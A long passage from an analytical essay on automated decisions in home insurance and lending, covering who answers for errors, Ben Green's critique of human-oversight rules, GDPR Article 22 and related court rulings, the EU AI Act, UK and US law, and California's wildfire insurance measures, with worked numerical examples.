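The tracking condition leaves open the hard question of whose reasons count. Suppose the insurer wants to drop owners who make small claims, and the software identifies them perfectly. The system then responds very well to the insurer's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the reasons to be moral ones, but the insurer, its customers and its regulator may well disagree about which reasons qualify.

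Neither condition determines who deserves blame when a system fails to meet it. In the roof case, though, somebody decided to send out notices without checking that anyone understood the whole process. Even if nobody controlled the roof grade, that person controlled the decision to send the notices.

### Can the insurer answer for everything?

An obvious objection is that there is no gap in responsibility. The insurer chose the software, knew it would make mistakes, saved money by using it and could have stopped, so it should answer for the results just as it would if it had employed a careless inspector. This holds even if no employee can predict what the software will do, because the insurer can explain its choice, compensate the owner and change the system.

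This is a good answer to two of the four questions, who must explain and who must pay. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost, for example through taxes or insurance. Spreading costs is an insurer's business, so an insurer should be able to spread a cost of $1,500.

The best reply is that explaining and paying are different from deserving blame. The owner may want somebody to admit that the decision was wrong and feel bad about it, and a company can't feel bad. It can also treat compensation as a business expense and carry on. Suppose each of the 475 owners with sound roofs loses $1,500, a total of $712,500, and inspecting all 925 flagged roofs costs $150 each, or $138,750. If the insurer had to compensate every owner, it would save money by inspecting. But if it compensates only the owners who complain, and one in ten does, it pays about $71,000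 and has no financial reason to inspect. Inspecting would be cheaper only if more than 19% of the owners complained.

The defender of the objection can answer that the insurer should put a named manager in charge of these errors in advance. If the manager never looks at the complaints, he deserves blame for that neglect, even though he had never heard of the house on the river bend. This seems right, and it covers nearly every version of the roof case except the first error over the grey shingles, where everyone had tested the software sensibly. The insurer should still explain and pay for that error, but there may be nobody to blame. People accept this about many other accidents, and they may not need a new theory of responsibility to accept it here.

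### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

If reviewers like the underwriter often miss errors, requiring human review may make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, a term none of the seven defines precisely.

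He starts from the claim that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Experiments on human review give this a good deal of support, though some of them found that experienced staff do catch errors. If he is right, allowing an algorithm only if a person oversees it removes an objection to the algorithm but not the harm. It also shifts blame from the people who chose the algorithm to the people who operate it.

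Green describes the case of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system made a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's public employment service justified using an algorithm by praising its objectivity and precision, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits.

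It is also odd to ask an agency's staff to spot an algorithm's bad predictions when the agency usually adopts the algorithm because it predicts better than they do. Green finds similar circular reasoning in a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. But there is no point in using a score if it never changes a sentence.

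Even perfect reviewers wouldn't fully satisfy him, because some systems are unjust however accurate they are, and good reviewers would make those systems harder to oppose. Suppose it were wrong for an insurer to stop insuring families because their roofs are old. An underwriter who made sure that every family dropped had an old roof would then help the insurer defend a bad policy.

Green doesn't propose to remove the reviewers and leave the software to decide. He wants the agency to justify using the algorithm before it starts. First it would have to show in writing that the use is acceptable in principle, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for what is at stake. He summarises the last two points in a grid:

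| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People mainly decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mainly decides | People mainly decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they can do it, first from experiments with members of the public and then from experiments with its own staff. It would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. The public or an elected body would then review the justification and approve or reject it. His model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

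The grid helps in the roof case because it separates two decisions that the insurer made with a single click. Deciding whether a roof is worn takes little discretion, and software could do most of it if the photographs were recent, but deciding whether a family should lose its policy takes more discretion.

Green writes about governments, though he thinks much of his analysis also applies elsewhere. An insurer has no voters to approve its plans, so a regulator would have to approve them instead. His proposal could also block a flawed algorithm that is still better than the staff it would assist. Green replies that an agency can improve its decisions in other ways, but it might not do so.

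In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) take the more conventional approach of matching the form of oversight to the risk. People would take part in decisions where the risk is medium or high, and would only monitor the system where it is low. This is easier for a company to apply. But losing home insurance is serious, so their method would probably have a person take part in the decision, as one already did at the insurer. An error can be serious without the reviewer being able to catch it. They acknowledge part of this problem, warning that adding a person doesn't settle who is accountable and that reviewers need training and enough authority to challenge the software.

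### Mercy, unusual facts and being heard

Another reason to involve a person is to allow exceptions when the software's prediction is correct. Suppose the roof is bad, but the owner is being treated for cancer and a roofer is due in six weeks. The score is correct and the rule is clear, yet a decent underwriter might extend the policy for two months. A study that counted only correct predictions would count the extension as a mistake. However, such exceptions may go to whoever tells the best story, and other customers bear the cost. The insurer could reduce both problems by offering the extension to anyone with a signed roofing contract, but no list of exceptions will cover every case in which a person would want to make one.

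A second reason is that some cases are unusual. An owner may have planted grass on his roof deliberately, and software trained on few such roofs could easily grade it as decay. Green accepts this point. Algorithms follow rules that somebody fixed in advance or that they learned from past cases, and they can't reconsider those rules when a new case doesn't fit, whereas a person can if she has time to notice the problem.

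The owner may also want someone to listen to him. He can accept an unfavourable decision more easily if he has put his side to a person who could have changed it. Green cites research in which people thought algorithms' decisions were less fair than humans', and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. This gives the insurer a reason to let owners speak to somebody, though it doesn't prove that the human decisions were fairer. Another reason is that the owner in the roof case would have mentioned his new roof right away.

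The underwriter approved the decision in three minutes without speaking to the owner. She didn't have time to notice anything unusual or permission to grant an extension. At her usual pace of three minutes per file, reviewing the 925 flagged files takes about 46 hours. An employee with the power to postpone non-renewals who spent twenty minutes on the phone with each owner would need about 308 hours, or nearly eight weeks of full-time work.

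## When does the law give people a right to a human decision?

The insurer dropped the owner of the house on the river bend without speaking to him, and few laws would have required it to speak to him first. A law can require a person to make a decision, let the affected individual ask a person to review it, or only require the firm to explain it. European law gives borrowers some protection of each kind, while American law mostly gives them a right to an explanation. In both Europe and the United States, owners who lose home insurance have weaker or less certain rights than borrowers.

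### Article 22 of the GDPR, condition by condition

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, this rule applies only if three conditions all hold.

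**There is a decision about an individual.** An insurer makes such a decision when it uses a flood map of a whole valley to end somebody's policy, but the map alone is not one. The GDPR protects only living people, so a company that owns a block of flats can't rely on Article 22 when it loses its insurance.

**The decision is solely automated.** A decision still counts as solely automated if an employee just clicks "approve" on everything. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. A court applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Uber had not heard the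 drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

The insurer of the house on the river bend might have the same difficulty, because its underwriter had the authority to reject a recommendation but not enough information to evaluate it.

**The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Ending a home insurance policy probably counts too, because most mortgage lenders require one, but raising the premium by €20 a year probably doesn't.

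If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that the EU's highest court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never object.

Under three exceptions, a firm may automate the decision if doing so is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision (text published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy). A national law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. Germany has passed such a law for insurance claims. Except for some medical bills, it lets software grant claims but not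 refuse them, so an insurer that wants to automate other refusals must rely on a contract or consent.

Lenders most often argue about the word "necessary". European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* describes the contract exception as narrow, because the company must justify why the contract genuinely needs an automated decision. A village bank with forty applications a week would struggle to justify this, since its staff could read them. An online lender with 10,000 applications a day has a better argument, because it would need about 208 full-time employees to spend ten minutes on each. However, the lender created part of the problem itself by promising customers an answer within a minute.

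When an exception applies, the right to a human decision becomes a right to ask for human review afterwards, which takes the firm much less time. In the earlier roof example, phoning all 925 flagged owners took about 308 hours. If only 5% of them asked for a review, the calls would take about 15 hours. But the insurer would not hear from the other 95%, including most of the owners with sound roofs.

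### When the score is already the decision

Lenders often buy a credit score from another company, which makes it less clear who decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline because it considered the details a trade secret.

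SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number, and that any harm came from the lender's independent decision. The court rejected this argument, according to the National Law Review. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

Verfassungsblog traces the result to the referring German court's finding that an insufficient SCHUFA score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender made a decision, only the lender would have to give OQ an explanation, but the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

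The judgment leaves open how much a lender must rely on a score for that to count as "strongly". Suppose that 1,000 applicants fall below a bank's preferred score. If the bank refuses 980 of them without looking further, the judgment clearly applies. If loan officers read the payslips and refuse 600, it is much less clear that it does. Even 980 refusals wouldn't be enough to show that it applies if the officers had read every file, because they might have refused the same people without the score. A court could compare applicants with similar finances who fall just above and just below the preferred score. If the bank accepts nearly all of the first group and refuses nearly all of the second, its decisions depend on the score.

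A bank can therefore avoid Article 22 by having its officers weigh the score against other evidence. This is a good result if the officers weigh the evidence well. But in the European Commission's experiment, bankers followed only some of a biased model's recommendations, and their decisions still reflected its bias. A bank with such officers might well avoid Article 22, and its applicants would lose the legal protection without getting a fairer decision.

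The ruling didn't make credit scoring illegal. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* says the German court still had to decide whether the score had played a determining role in the decision to refuse OQ a loan, whether an exception allowed it, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for lawful automated decisions. Michalsons, a law firm, adds that the court had to consider whether a national exemption permitted such scoring.

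It is unclear whether the same reasoning covers a company that sells wildfire scores. An insurer that drops every house that scores 8 draws on the score as strongly as any lender. But the CJEU ruled on a score that used personal data to estimate the probability that a person would pay her debts. A wildfire score describes a building, and the company that produces it may not know who lives there. The score is much easier to classify as personal data once the insurer attaches it to a named customer's policy. An owner therefore has a stronger claim against the insurer than against the company that produced the score.

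### What the explanation has to contain

The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these automated decisions. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU had to decide what that means. CK, an Austrian customer, couldn't get a mobile phone contract, which the CJEU's press release says would have cost €10 a month, after failing an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by failing to explain the check, but the court responsible for enforcing that decision didn't know what the company had to hand over.

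The CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A complicated formula, or a description of every step in the calculation, would not meet this duty, because she couldn't understand it.

Suppose, for example, that a lender starts every applicant at 600 points and refuses anyone below 540. One applicant loses 40 points for a late payment, 35 for a credit card near its limit and 15 for having moved recently, which leaves her with 510. The lender could send her this:

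| If this had been different | Your score would have been | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 550 | Loan |
| A low balance on the credit card | 545 | Loan |
| No recent move | 525 | Refusal |

This is far more useful to her than the formula. She can check whether the late payment was really hers, and she can pay off the card before applying again. With a machine learning model, the lender would have to rerun the software on altered versions of her file, because a late payment might lower one applicant's score by 40 points and another's by only 10. The table still doesn't show whether 540 is a sensible cut-off.

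A similar explanation might help an owner whose house has a high wildfire score because of brush near the walls. It would help less if the main factor was the hillside the house stands on.

Companies can't refuse to explain a decision just by citing trade secrets. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company instead shows the disputed material to a court or authority in closed proceedings, which then weighs the customer's right against the secret. This stops companies from deciding for themselves what to keep secret, but few people will go to court over €10 a month.

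This right to an explanation applies to decisions covered by Article 22. If a loan officer genuinely made the decision, the applicant can still ask for a copy of her data, but the GDPR may not entitle her to an explanation of how the model used it.

### The proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 was still in force, unamended, in December 2026. The European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would allow solely automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. The proposal would also let a firm treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

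In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi welcomed an early draft by the member states that left out the proposed change to Article 22. By June 2026 the change was back, at least in part. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from that month, stated that a firm could still automate a decision that a human could have taken. If several automated methods would work equally well, the firm would have to use the least intrusive one.

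The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on October 21. That position is not law. *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, reported in late November that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its own.

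Supporters of the change reasonably argue that a person could take almost any decision if the firm hired enough staff, so a very strict reading of "necessary" would leave the contract exception with almost nothing to cover. But the change would matter in practice. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to the Uber drivers in a study for the European Trade Union Institute. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports their conclusion that Uber would have been in a stronger position to justify its automated decisions. The village bank with forty applications a week would also be in a stronger position. Its applicants could still ask for a person to review a refusal, because the Commission did not propose to remove that safeguard.

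### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the firms that make and use AI systems, and its strictest rules for ordinary business cover uses it calls high-risk. Annex III lists these uses. They include evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Home insurance isn't on the list, so an insurer can end a policy because of a wildfire score without triggering the high-risk duties. The Commission can add uses to the list.

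These rules could therefore apply to a flood score when a bank uses it but not when an insurer does. If the bank builds the score into software that estimates a borrower's chance of default, the software evaluates creditworthiness and is probably high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The bank must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them.

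None of this gives a refused applicant the right to have a person decide her case. One trained employee who monitors thousands of automated refusals, and can stop the system if something looks wrong, could satisfy Article 14. Making employees aware of bias may do little, since the professionals in the European Commission's experiment passed on the model's bias despite a warning.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act is more useful to an applicant. It lets someone seriously harmed by a decision ask the bank for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person made based on the system's output, so it would help an applicant whose loan officer glanced at the score and agreed with it.

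In the summer of 2026, the EU postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the adoption of the postponement to June 29. Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, so an applicant can't count on it before December 2027. The Act also generally exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design. A bank that keeps using an old credit model could therefore stay outside these rules for years.

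### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU. As Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to let software refuse a loan. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so these limits are more relevant to life insurance than to home insurance.

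For other significant decisions, the firm must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These rules aren't limited to particular industries, so they can cover a home insurance policy as well as a loan.

The safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. To judge this, a firm must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, the reviewer must play an active part, have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and weigh it with the other available information. An underwriter who approves 160 files a day from a score and a roof grade would have trouble passing this test. But a firm that believes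 its reviewers pass has no reason to mention the safeguards in its letter to the customer, and the customer sees nothing else.

British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU gave it after the UK had left the EU. A person refused credit in London therefore can't assume that the agency that scored her has made a decision about her.

### The United States

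American federal law gives a refused borrower a right to reasons, but not to a human review of the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must state the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary on the rules suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

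If a lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant how to get a free copy and dispute errors. The notice must state that the agency did not make the decision. In the EU, that statement would sometimes be wrong under the SCHUFA judgment.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers insurance, so an insurer that raises a premium because of a customer's credit history must send a similar notice. A wildfire score probably falls outside the Act, because the score describes land and buildings, not the customer's credit, character or way of life. The owner then depends on state insurance law. In California, an insurer must give at least 75 days' notice of a non-renewal and state its reasons, and the owner can appeal the wildfire score. But the insurer can comply with the notice rule by truthfully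 writing that the score was too high.

In health insurance, some states require a person to make certain refusals. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to make any decision that a treatment isn't medically necessary. Texas has banned the firms that review treatment from using automated systems to make such refusals, even in part. A 2025 Florida bill would have required a qualified person to make every decision to deny an insurance claim, including claims on homes, but it didn't pass. Because the bill was about claims, it wouldn't have helped a homeowner whose insurer declined to renew their policy.

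Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further for borrowers. A firm that used AI as a substantial factor in refusing a loan would have to explain the refusal, let the applicant correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The Act deemed insurers compliant if they were subject to the state's insurance rules on algorithms. The legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026 while lawmakers argued over whether to rewrite it, so the current text may differ from the 2024 version described here.

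California's privacy regulator has also written rules on automated decisions, which businesses have to follow from January 1, 2027. The rules cover lending and let people opt out of some automated decisions, unless the business lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. But the regulator dropped insurance from the list of significant decisions before finishing the rules, and California's privacy law exempts personal data that a federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes most of what a mortgage lender collects.

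### A refused loan and a lost home policy

These rules give quite different results for a borrower refused on a credit score and an owner who loses his policy over a wildfire score:

| | Loan refused on a credit score | Home policy ended on a wildfire score |
|---|---|---|
| EU, December 2026 | Article 22 applies if software decided or the lender drew strongly on the score | Article 22 may apply to the insurer, but its application to the score's maker is uncertain |
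| EU, from December 2027 | The AI Act adds trained overseers and a right to an explanation, if it covers the system | The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply |
| UK | A person must reconsider on request, unless one was already meaningfully involved | The same |
| US | Specific reasons, and a chance to correct the credit report | Notice and reasons under state law, but no general right to a human decision |

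Suppose the applicant with 510 points lives in Germany, and the late payment belonged to somebody else with the same name. The explanation reveals the mistake, a person at the lender corrects it, her score rises to 550, and she gets the loan. If the payment was hers, the same person can listen carefully and still refuse her, because the law entitles her only to a reconsideration.

Now suppose the house on the ridge is in Portugal. The owner's new roof still doesn't bring the annual chance of a fire below the insurer's cut-off, so he asks for a person to intervene. The underwriter tells him that she isn't allowed to depart from the cut-off. He can argue with good reason that this isn't human intervention, because she can't change the outcome. The insurer could fix this by letting a senior underwriter make exceptions. If the senior underwriter considered his evidence and decided that the cut-off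 was right for this house, he would have no further right under Article 22.

The homeowner would have a weaker claim to a human decision if the insurer's directors had looked at a map and voted to stop insuring the whole ridge, because people would have made that decision, even if none of them had considered his house. A seller who loses buyers over a public flood score is in a similar position, since each buyer is a person who decided to look elsewhere.

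## How do regulators check the models that insurers and lenders use?

A property owner who has the right to speak to a person can still lose his policy, because that person may be unable to change the cut-off or examine the model. Regulators can require firms to explain both the cut-off and the model. They can examine a model before an insurer uses it, make a bank test its own models, or have firms show how they treated thousands of customers.

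California's measures on wildfire deal with four separate decisions:

| What the insurer decides | California's measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much to collect in total for wildfire | Review of catastrophe models | In force since December 2024 |
| How much more one house pays than another | Rules on wildfire scores | In force since 2022 |
| Whether to renew a policy | SB 1301 | Signed in September 2026, starts in 2028 |
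| Whether to refuse a fire-safe house | SB 1076 | Failed in committee in April 2026 |

### Reviewing a catastrophe model before it supports a rate

Until December 2024, California insurers could use models to divide wildfire costs among houses, but generally not to project their total wildfire losses when they asked to change their rates. They can now also use catastrophe models to project those total losses, on two conditions.

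*Use of Catastrophe Models*, in the California Code of Regulations, requires an insurer to show that the catastrophe model it uses is based on the best available science, that its own use of the model gives the most actuarially sound estimate, and that the model accounts for work to reduce risk. That work includes prescribed burning, forest management and changes to houses.

The insurer also has to commit to covering homes in fire-prone areas. Under the usual standard, as the fire engineer Wittasek explains in *The First PRID*, its share of the insured homes in distressed areas has to equal 85% of its statewide market share. If an insurer has 10% of the state's market and the distressed areas contain 500,000 insured homes, it needs to cover 42,500 of them (0.10 × 0.85 × 500,000). It can instead choose an alternative based on a 5% increase. If it doesn't make reasonable progress, it has to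 file new rates without the catastrophe model.

A model's supplier can ask the state to review the model in advance, through a procedure called a Pre-Application Required Information Determination. An official known as the Model Advisor runs the review. Anyone can apply to take part within five business days of the public notice, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The supplier then demonstrates the model and runs test cases, and the advisor lists the information that an insurer must file if it relies on the model.

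Verisk, which produces the FireLine score, was the first company to go through the review. The advisor began in February 2025 and finished in July. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025), she held 13 meetings with the company and the participants, who included Stanford researchers, an economist from the research organisation RAND and the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. She also gave Verisk input data to see how the predictions responded to changes in vegetation, buildings and policy terms. The results were consistent with the company's description of its model.

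These tests can catch a model that predicts more damage after an owner installs a safer roof, but they can't establish how often fires will occur. For the house on the ridge, the new roof cut the expected annual loss from $3,000 to $2,000 in one model and would cut it from $1,200 to $800 in the other. Both models show a reasonable reduction of one third, but the first model's loss estimates are 2.5 times the second's, with or without the new roof.

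The review is also not an approval of the model. The department states in its notice that the information "establishes the model meets applicable regulatory standards", but the California Code of Regulations' *Pre-Application Required Information Determination ("PRID") Procedure* defines the outcome as a "nonadjudicative initial determination" of what an insurer must file. The insurer still has to justify its rates. Consumer Watchdog (2024) objected that, under the proposed rules, nobody would have to prove a model reliable and unbiased before insurers used it. Florida, by contrast, has a state commission that decides whether each hurricane model meets published standards, and insurers have to use one that it has accepted.

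Consumer Watchdog also complained that the process is voluntary, which the California Department of Insurance's *PRID Procedure Q&A* (2025) confirms. That has limited effect, because the department's *Catastrophe Model Form* requires an insurer that uses an unreviewed wildfire model to submit the department's checklist with its rate application. A completed review lasts four years unless the supplier changes the model substantively, so the review mainly saves insurers from repeating the work.

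Secrecy is a more serious concern, because the model information stays confidential until an insurer files a complete rate application that relies on it. Consumer Watchdog (2024) argued in testimony that the non-disclosure agreements break a voter-approved state law that opens rate filings to the public. The department maintains that the law permits confidentiality until an insurer files. Wittasek calls this arrangement "a defensible administrative bargain", because the state gets a serious technical review without forcing a supplier to publish its methods before anybody uses them. But he thinks it restricts what the public can do.

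Cost also limits public participation in model reviews. California normally lets public-interest groups claim compensation for their work on rate cases. The Model Advisor ruled that taking part in a model review doesn't create that right, so a group can claim for its work on a review only after a later rate case that relies on it. Wittasek imagines a lawyer who does $200,000 worth of work on a review, then waits years for payment or never receives it.

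By spring 2026 the California Department of Insurance had completed reviews of models from Verisk, KCC and Moody's, and was reviewing one from Cotality. Its *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure* lists an insurance services firm and a community fire-safety group as the two outside participants in the Cotality review. Consumer Watchdog and Stanford aren't listed, which is consistent with Wittasek's worry about cost, though they may have had other reasons for not taking part.

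The notice about Verisk mentions no error that the review led a supplier to fix, which would be the best evidence that the review works. The results of the coverage commitments are also hard to judge so far. California Department of Insurance's *In a California "first," Commissioner Lara announces enforcement of regulation* (2024) promised more coverage in distressed areas. Consumer Watchdog's *New Bill Requires Insurance Companies to Offer and Renew Insurance Coverage* (2026) reports that since 2023 insurers have dropped twice as many policies in those areas as they have committed to sell by 2028. That count comes from a critic and starts before the rules took effect.

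### Rules for the score of a single house

The California rules on wildfire scores cover how insurers divide the total premium among houses. An insurer must tell the owner the score, where it falls in the range of possible scores, which features of the property influenced it, and how much the owner could save by taking each available safety measure. The discounts reward measures such as a fire-rated roof, closed eaves and a five-foot strip around the house clear of anything embers could ignite. If the owner appeals, the insurer has 30 days to answer in writing.

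Colorado passed a similar law in 2025. It requires property insurers that use wildfire scores or catastrophe models to share information about them with the state regulator, and to give credit for protective work, either in the model or through a discount. Owners in Colorado can also appeal. The annual notice that the regulator requires implements this law.

Both states leave the cut-off to the insurer, so the owner on the ridge could get his discount and still lose his policy.

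### SB 1076 and the insurers' objection

State Senator Sasha Renée Pérez, whose district includes the area burned by the Eaton Fire, tried to change this in February 2026 with SB 1076. The bill would have required insurers, starting in 2028, to offer and renew coverage for any home that met safety standards set by the state's insurance commissioner. Insurers that refused, or that stopped selling home insurance to avoid the requirement, would have faced a five-year ban on selling home and car insurance in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State bill would mandate insurance for homeowners who reduce wildfire risks*. An insurer with too many policies in one region could have asked for a temporary waiver.

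Rex Frazier, who leads a trade group for insurers, told the newspaper that the bill would make companies lose money in dangerous areas or leave the state, and would also create a crisis in car insurance. He represents the firms that would have had to comply, but large insurers had already limited or stopped new business in California, saying they couldn't raise rates fast enough.

Whether a mandate loses money depends on the price the insurer can charge. Return to the example in which regulation holds the premium for the ridge house to $3,500. After expenses, profit and the risk charge, $2,325 remains for losses. Using the model that gives a 1% chance of fire:

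| Roof | Expected annual loss | Left for losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $3,000 | $2,325 | −$675 |
| New | $2,000 | $2,325 | +$325 |

The insurer would lose money if it had to cover the house with its old roof, but not if the duty began after the owner replaced the roof. So the objection is weaker against a law that applies only to fire-safe homes. It becomes somewhat stronger if the state's standards reduce losses by less than expected, or if the price limit is lower.

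Insurers also worry about how many houses they would have to insure in one place. The $300 risk charge is based on the assumption that the insurer controls this number. If all 400 owners on the ridge met the standards and applied to the same company, one fire could hit all their houses, and the company would need much more capital. Supporters compared the bill with California's rule that car insurers must sell to good drivers. The comparison is useful on fairness, but good drivers who live near each other don't usually crash at the same time. The waiver would have dealt with this problem temporarily.

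Pérez agreed to reduce the bill to community pilot projects, with four years of guaranteed coverage for homeowners where the projects succeeded. The insurers still objected. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate committee kills bill mandating insurance coverage for wildfire safe homes* (2026) quotes Denni Ritter, an industry representative, who told the committee that the bill still replaced underwriting judgement with "a statutory mandate to accept risk".

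On April 22, three senators voted for the bill and two against, according to CalMatters' *SB 1076* (2026). Consumer Watchdog's *Legislation to Get Families the Home Insurance Benefits They Paid for* (2026) reports that the bill needed one more vote. It was the fourth bill of this kind to fail since 2020. The pilots might have shown how much community-wide work reduces losses, which both sides needed to know.

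### The non-renewal law of September 2026

The same committee passed SB 1301, by Senator Ben Allen. The law requires an insurer to explain a non-renewal and give the owner time to fix what they can, but it doesn't require the insurer to cover anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in late September, and it takes effect on January 1, 2028.

CalMatters' *SB 1301* (2026) summarises the main duties:

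- The insurer must give at least 90 days' notice of a non-renewal, instead of 75, with a detailed explanation in plain language.
- If the owner could fix the problem, the insurer must tell him at least 120 days before the policy ends what would keep him insured, and allow at least 90 days for the work.
- The insurer must hand over the non-aerial images it relied on and, if the owner asks, any inspection report.
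- It can't refuse to renew solely because of certain claims or because the owner asked a question about coverage. In some circumstances, it can't do so solely because of the roof's age.

If the house on the river bend were in California in 2028, the owner would learn that the insurer objected to his roof while he still had months to send the invoice for the new one. *New California Law Protects Homeowners From Losing Insurance* (Alin, 2026) mentions cases in which insurers dropped homes over roof mould or algae that didn't exist, and the law should also help with those.

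However, the error in the roof case came from a photograph taken from a plane, and the duty to hand over images doesn't cover aerial ones. The owner could learn that the insurer thinks his roof is bad without seeing the photograph or its date. This gap is strange because many insurers now assess roofs from above.

A June version of the bill also covered cuts to a policy's coverage (California Assembly Committee on Insurance, *SB 1301*, 2026), but the digest of the final law mentions only non-renewals. If the final text leaves cuts out, an insurer could avoid these duties by keeping the customer but removing part of the coverage.

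Insurers first opposed the bill. InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurance companies might have to start warning homeowners about cancellation* reports objections that it would expose trade secrets and discourage companies from doing business in the state. After amendments, a large trade group supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs fire insurance reforms but vetoes two bills addressing complaints* (2026). The law burdens insurers much less than SB 1076 would have, because they can still refuse a house for its location. Carmen Balber, who runs Consumer Watchdog, acknowledged that the law would only give owners in a fire-risk area more time to look for another insurer.

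### Discrimination tests and named managers

Wildfire rules don't cover insurance models that treat racial groups unequally, but a 2021 Colorado law bans insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. In 2023 the state regulator required life insurers to set up a governance programme, list the models they used and document how they checked them. It extended those requirements to car and health insurance in 2025, but not to home insurance.

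Requiring insurers to test their models helps only if the test can detect problems. In the study of 34 Illinois car insurers, the usual test for proxies found no problem at any of them, while a corrected version found one at all of them. If a regulator lets insurers choose their own method, an insurer can comply by using a test that is very unlikely to find a problem. A 2023 Colorado draft proposed a specific method for life insurers, who would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and then compare approvals and premiums by race.

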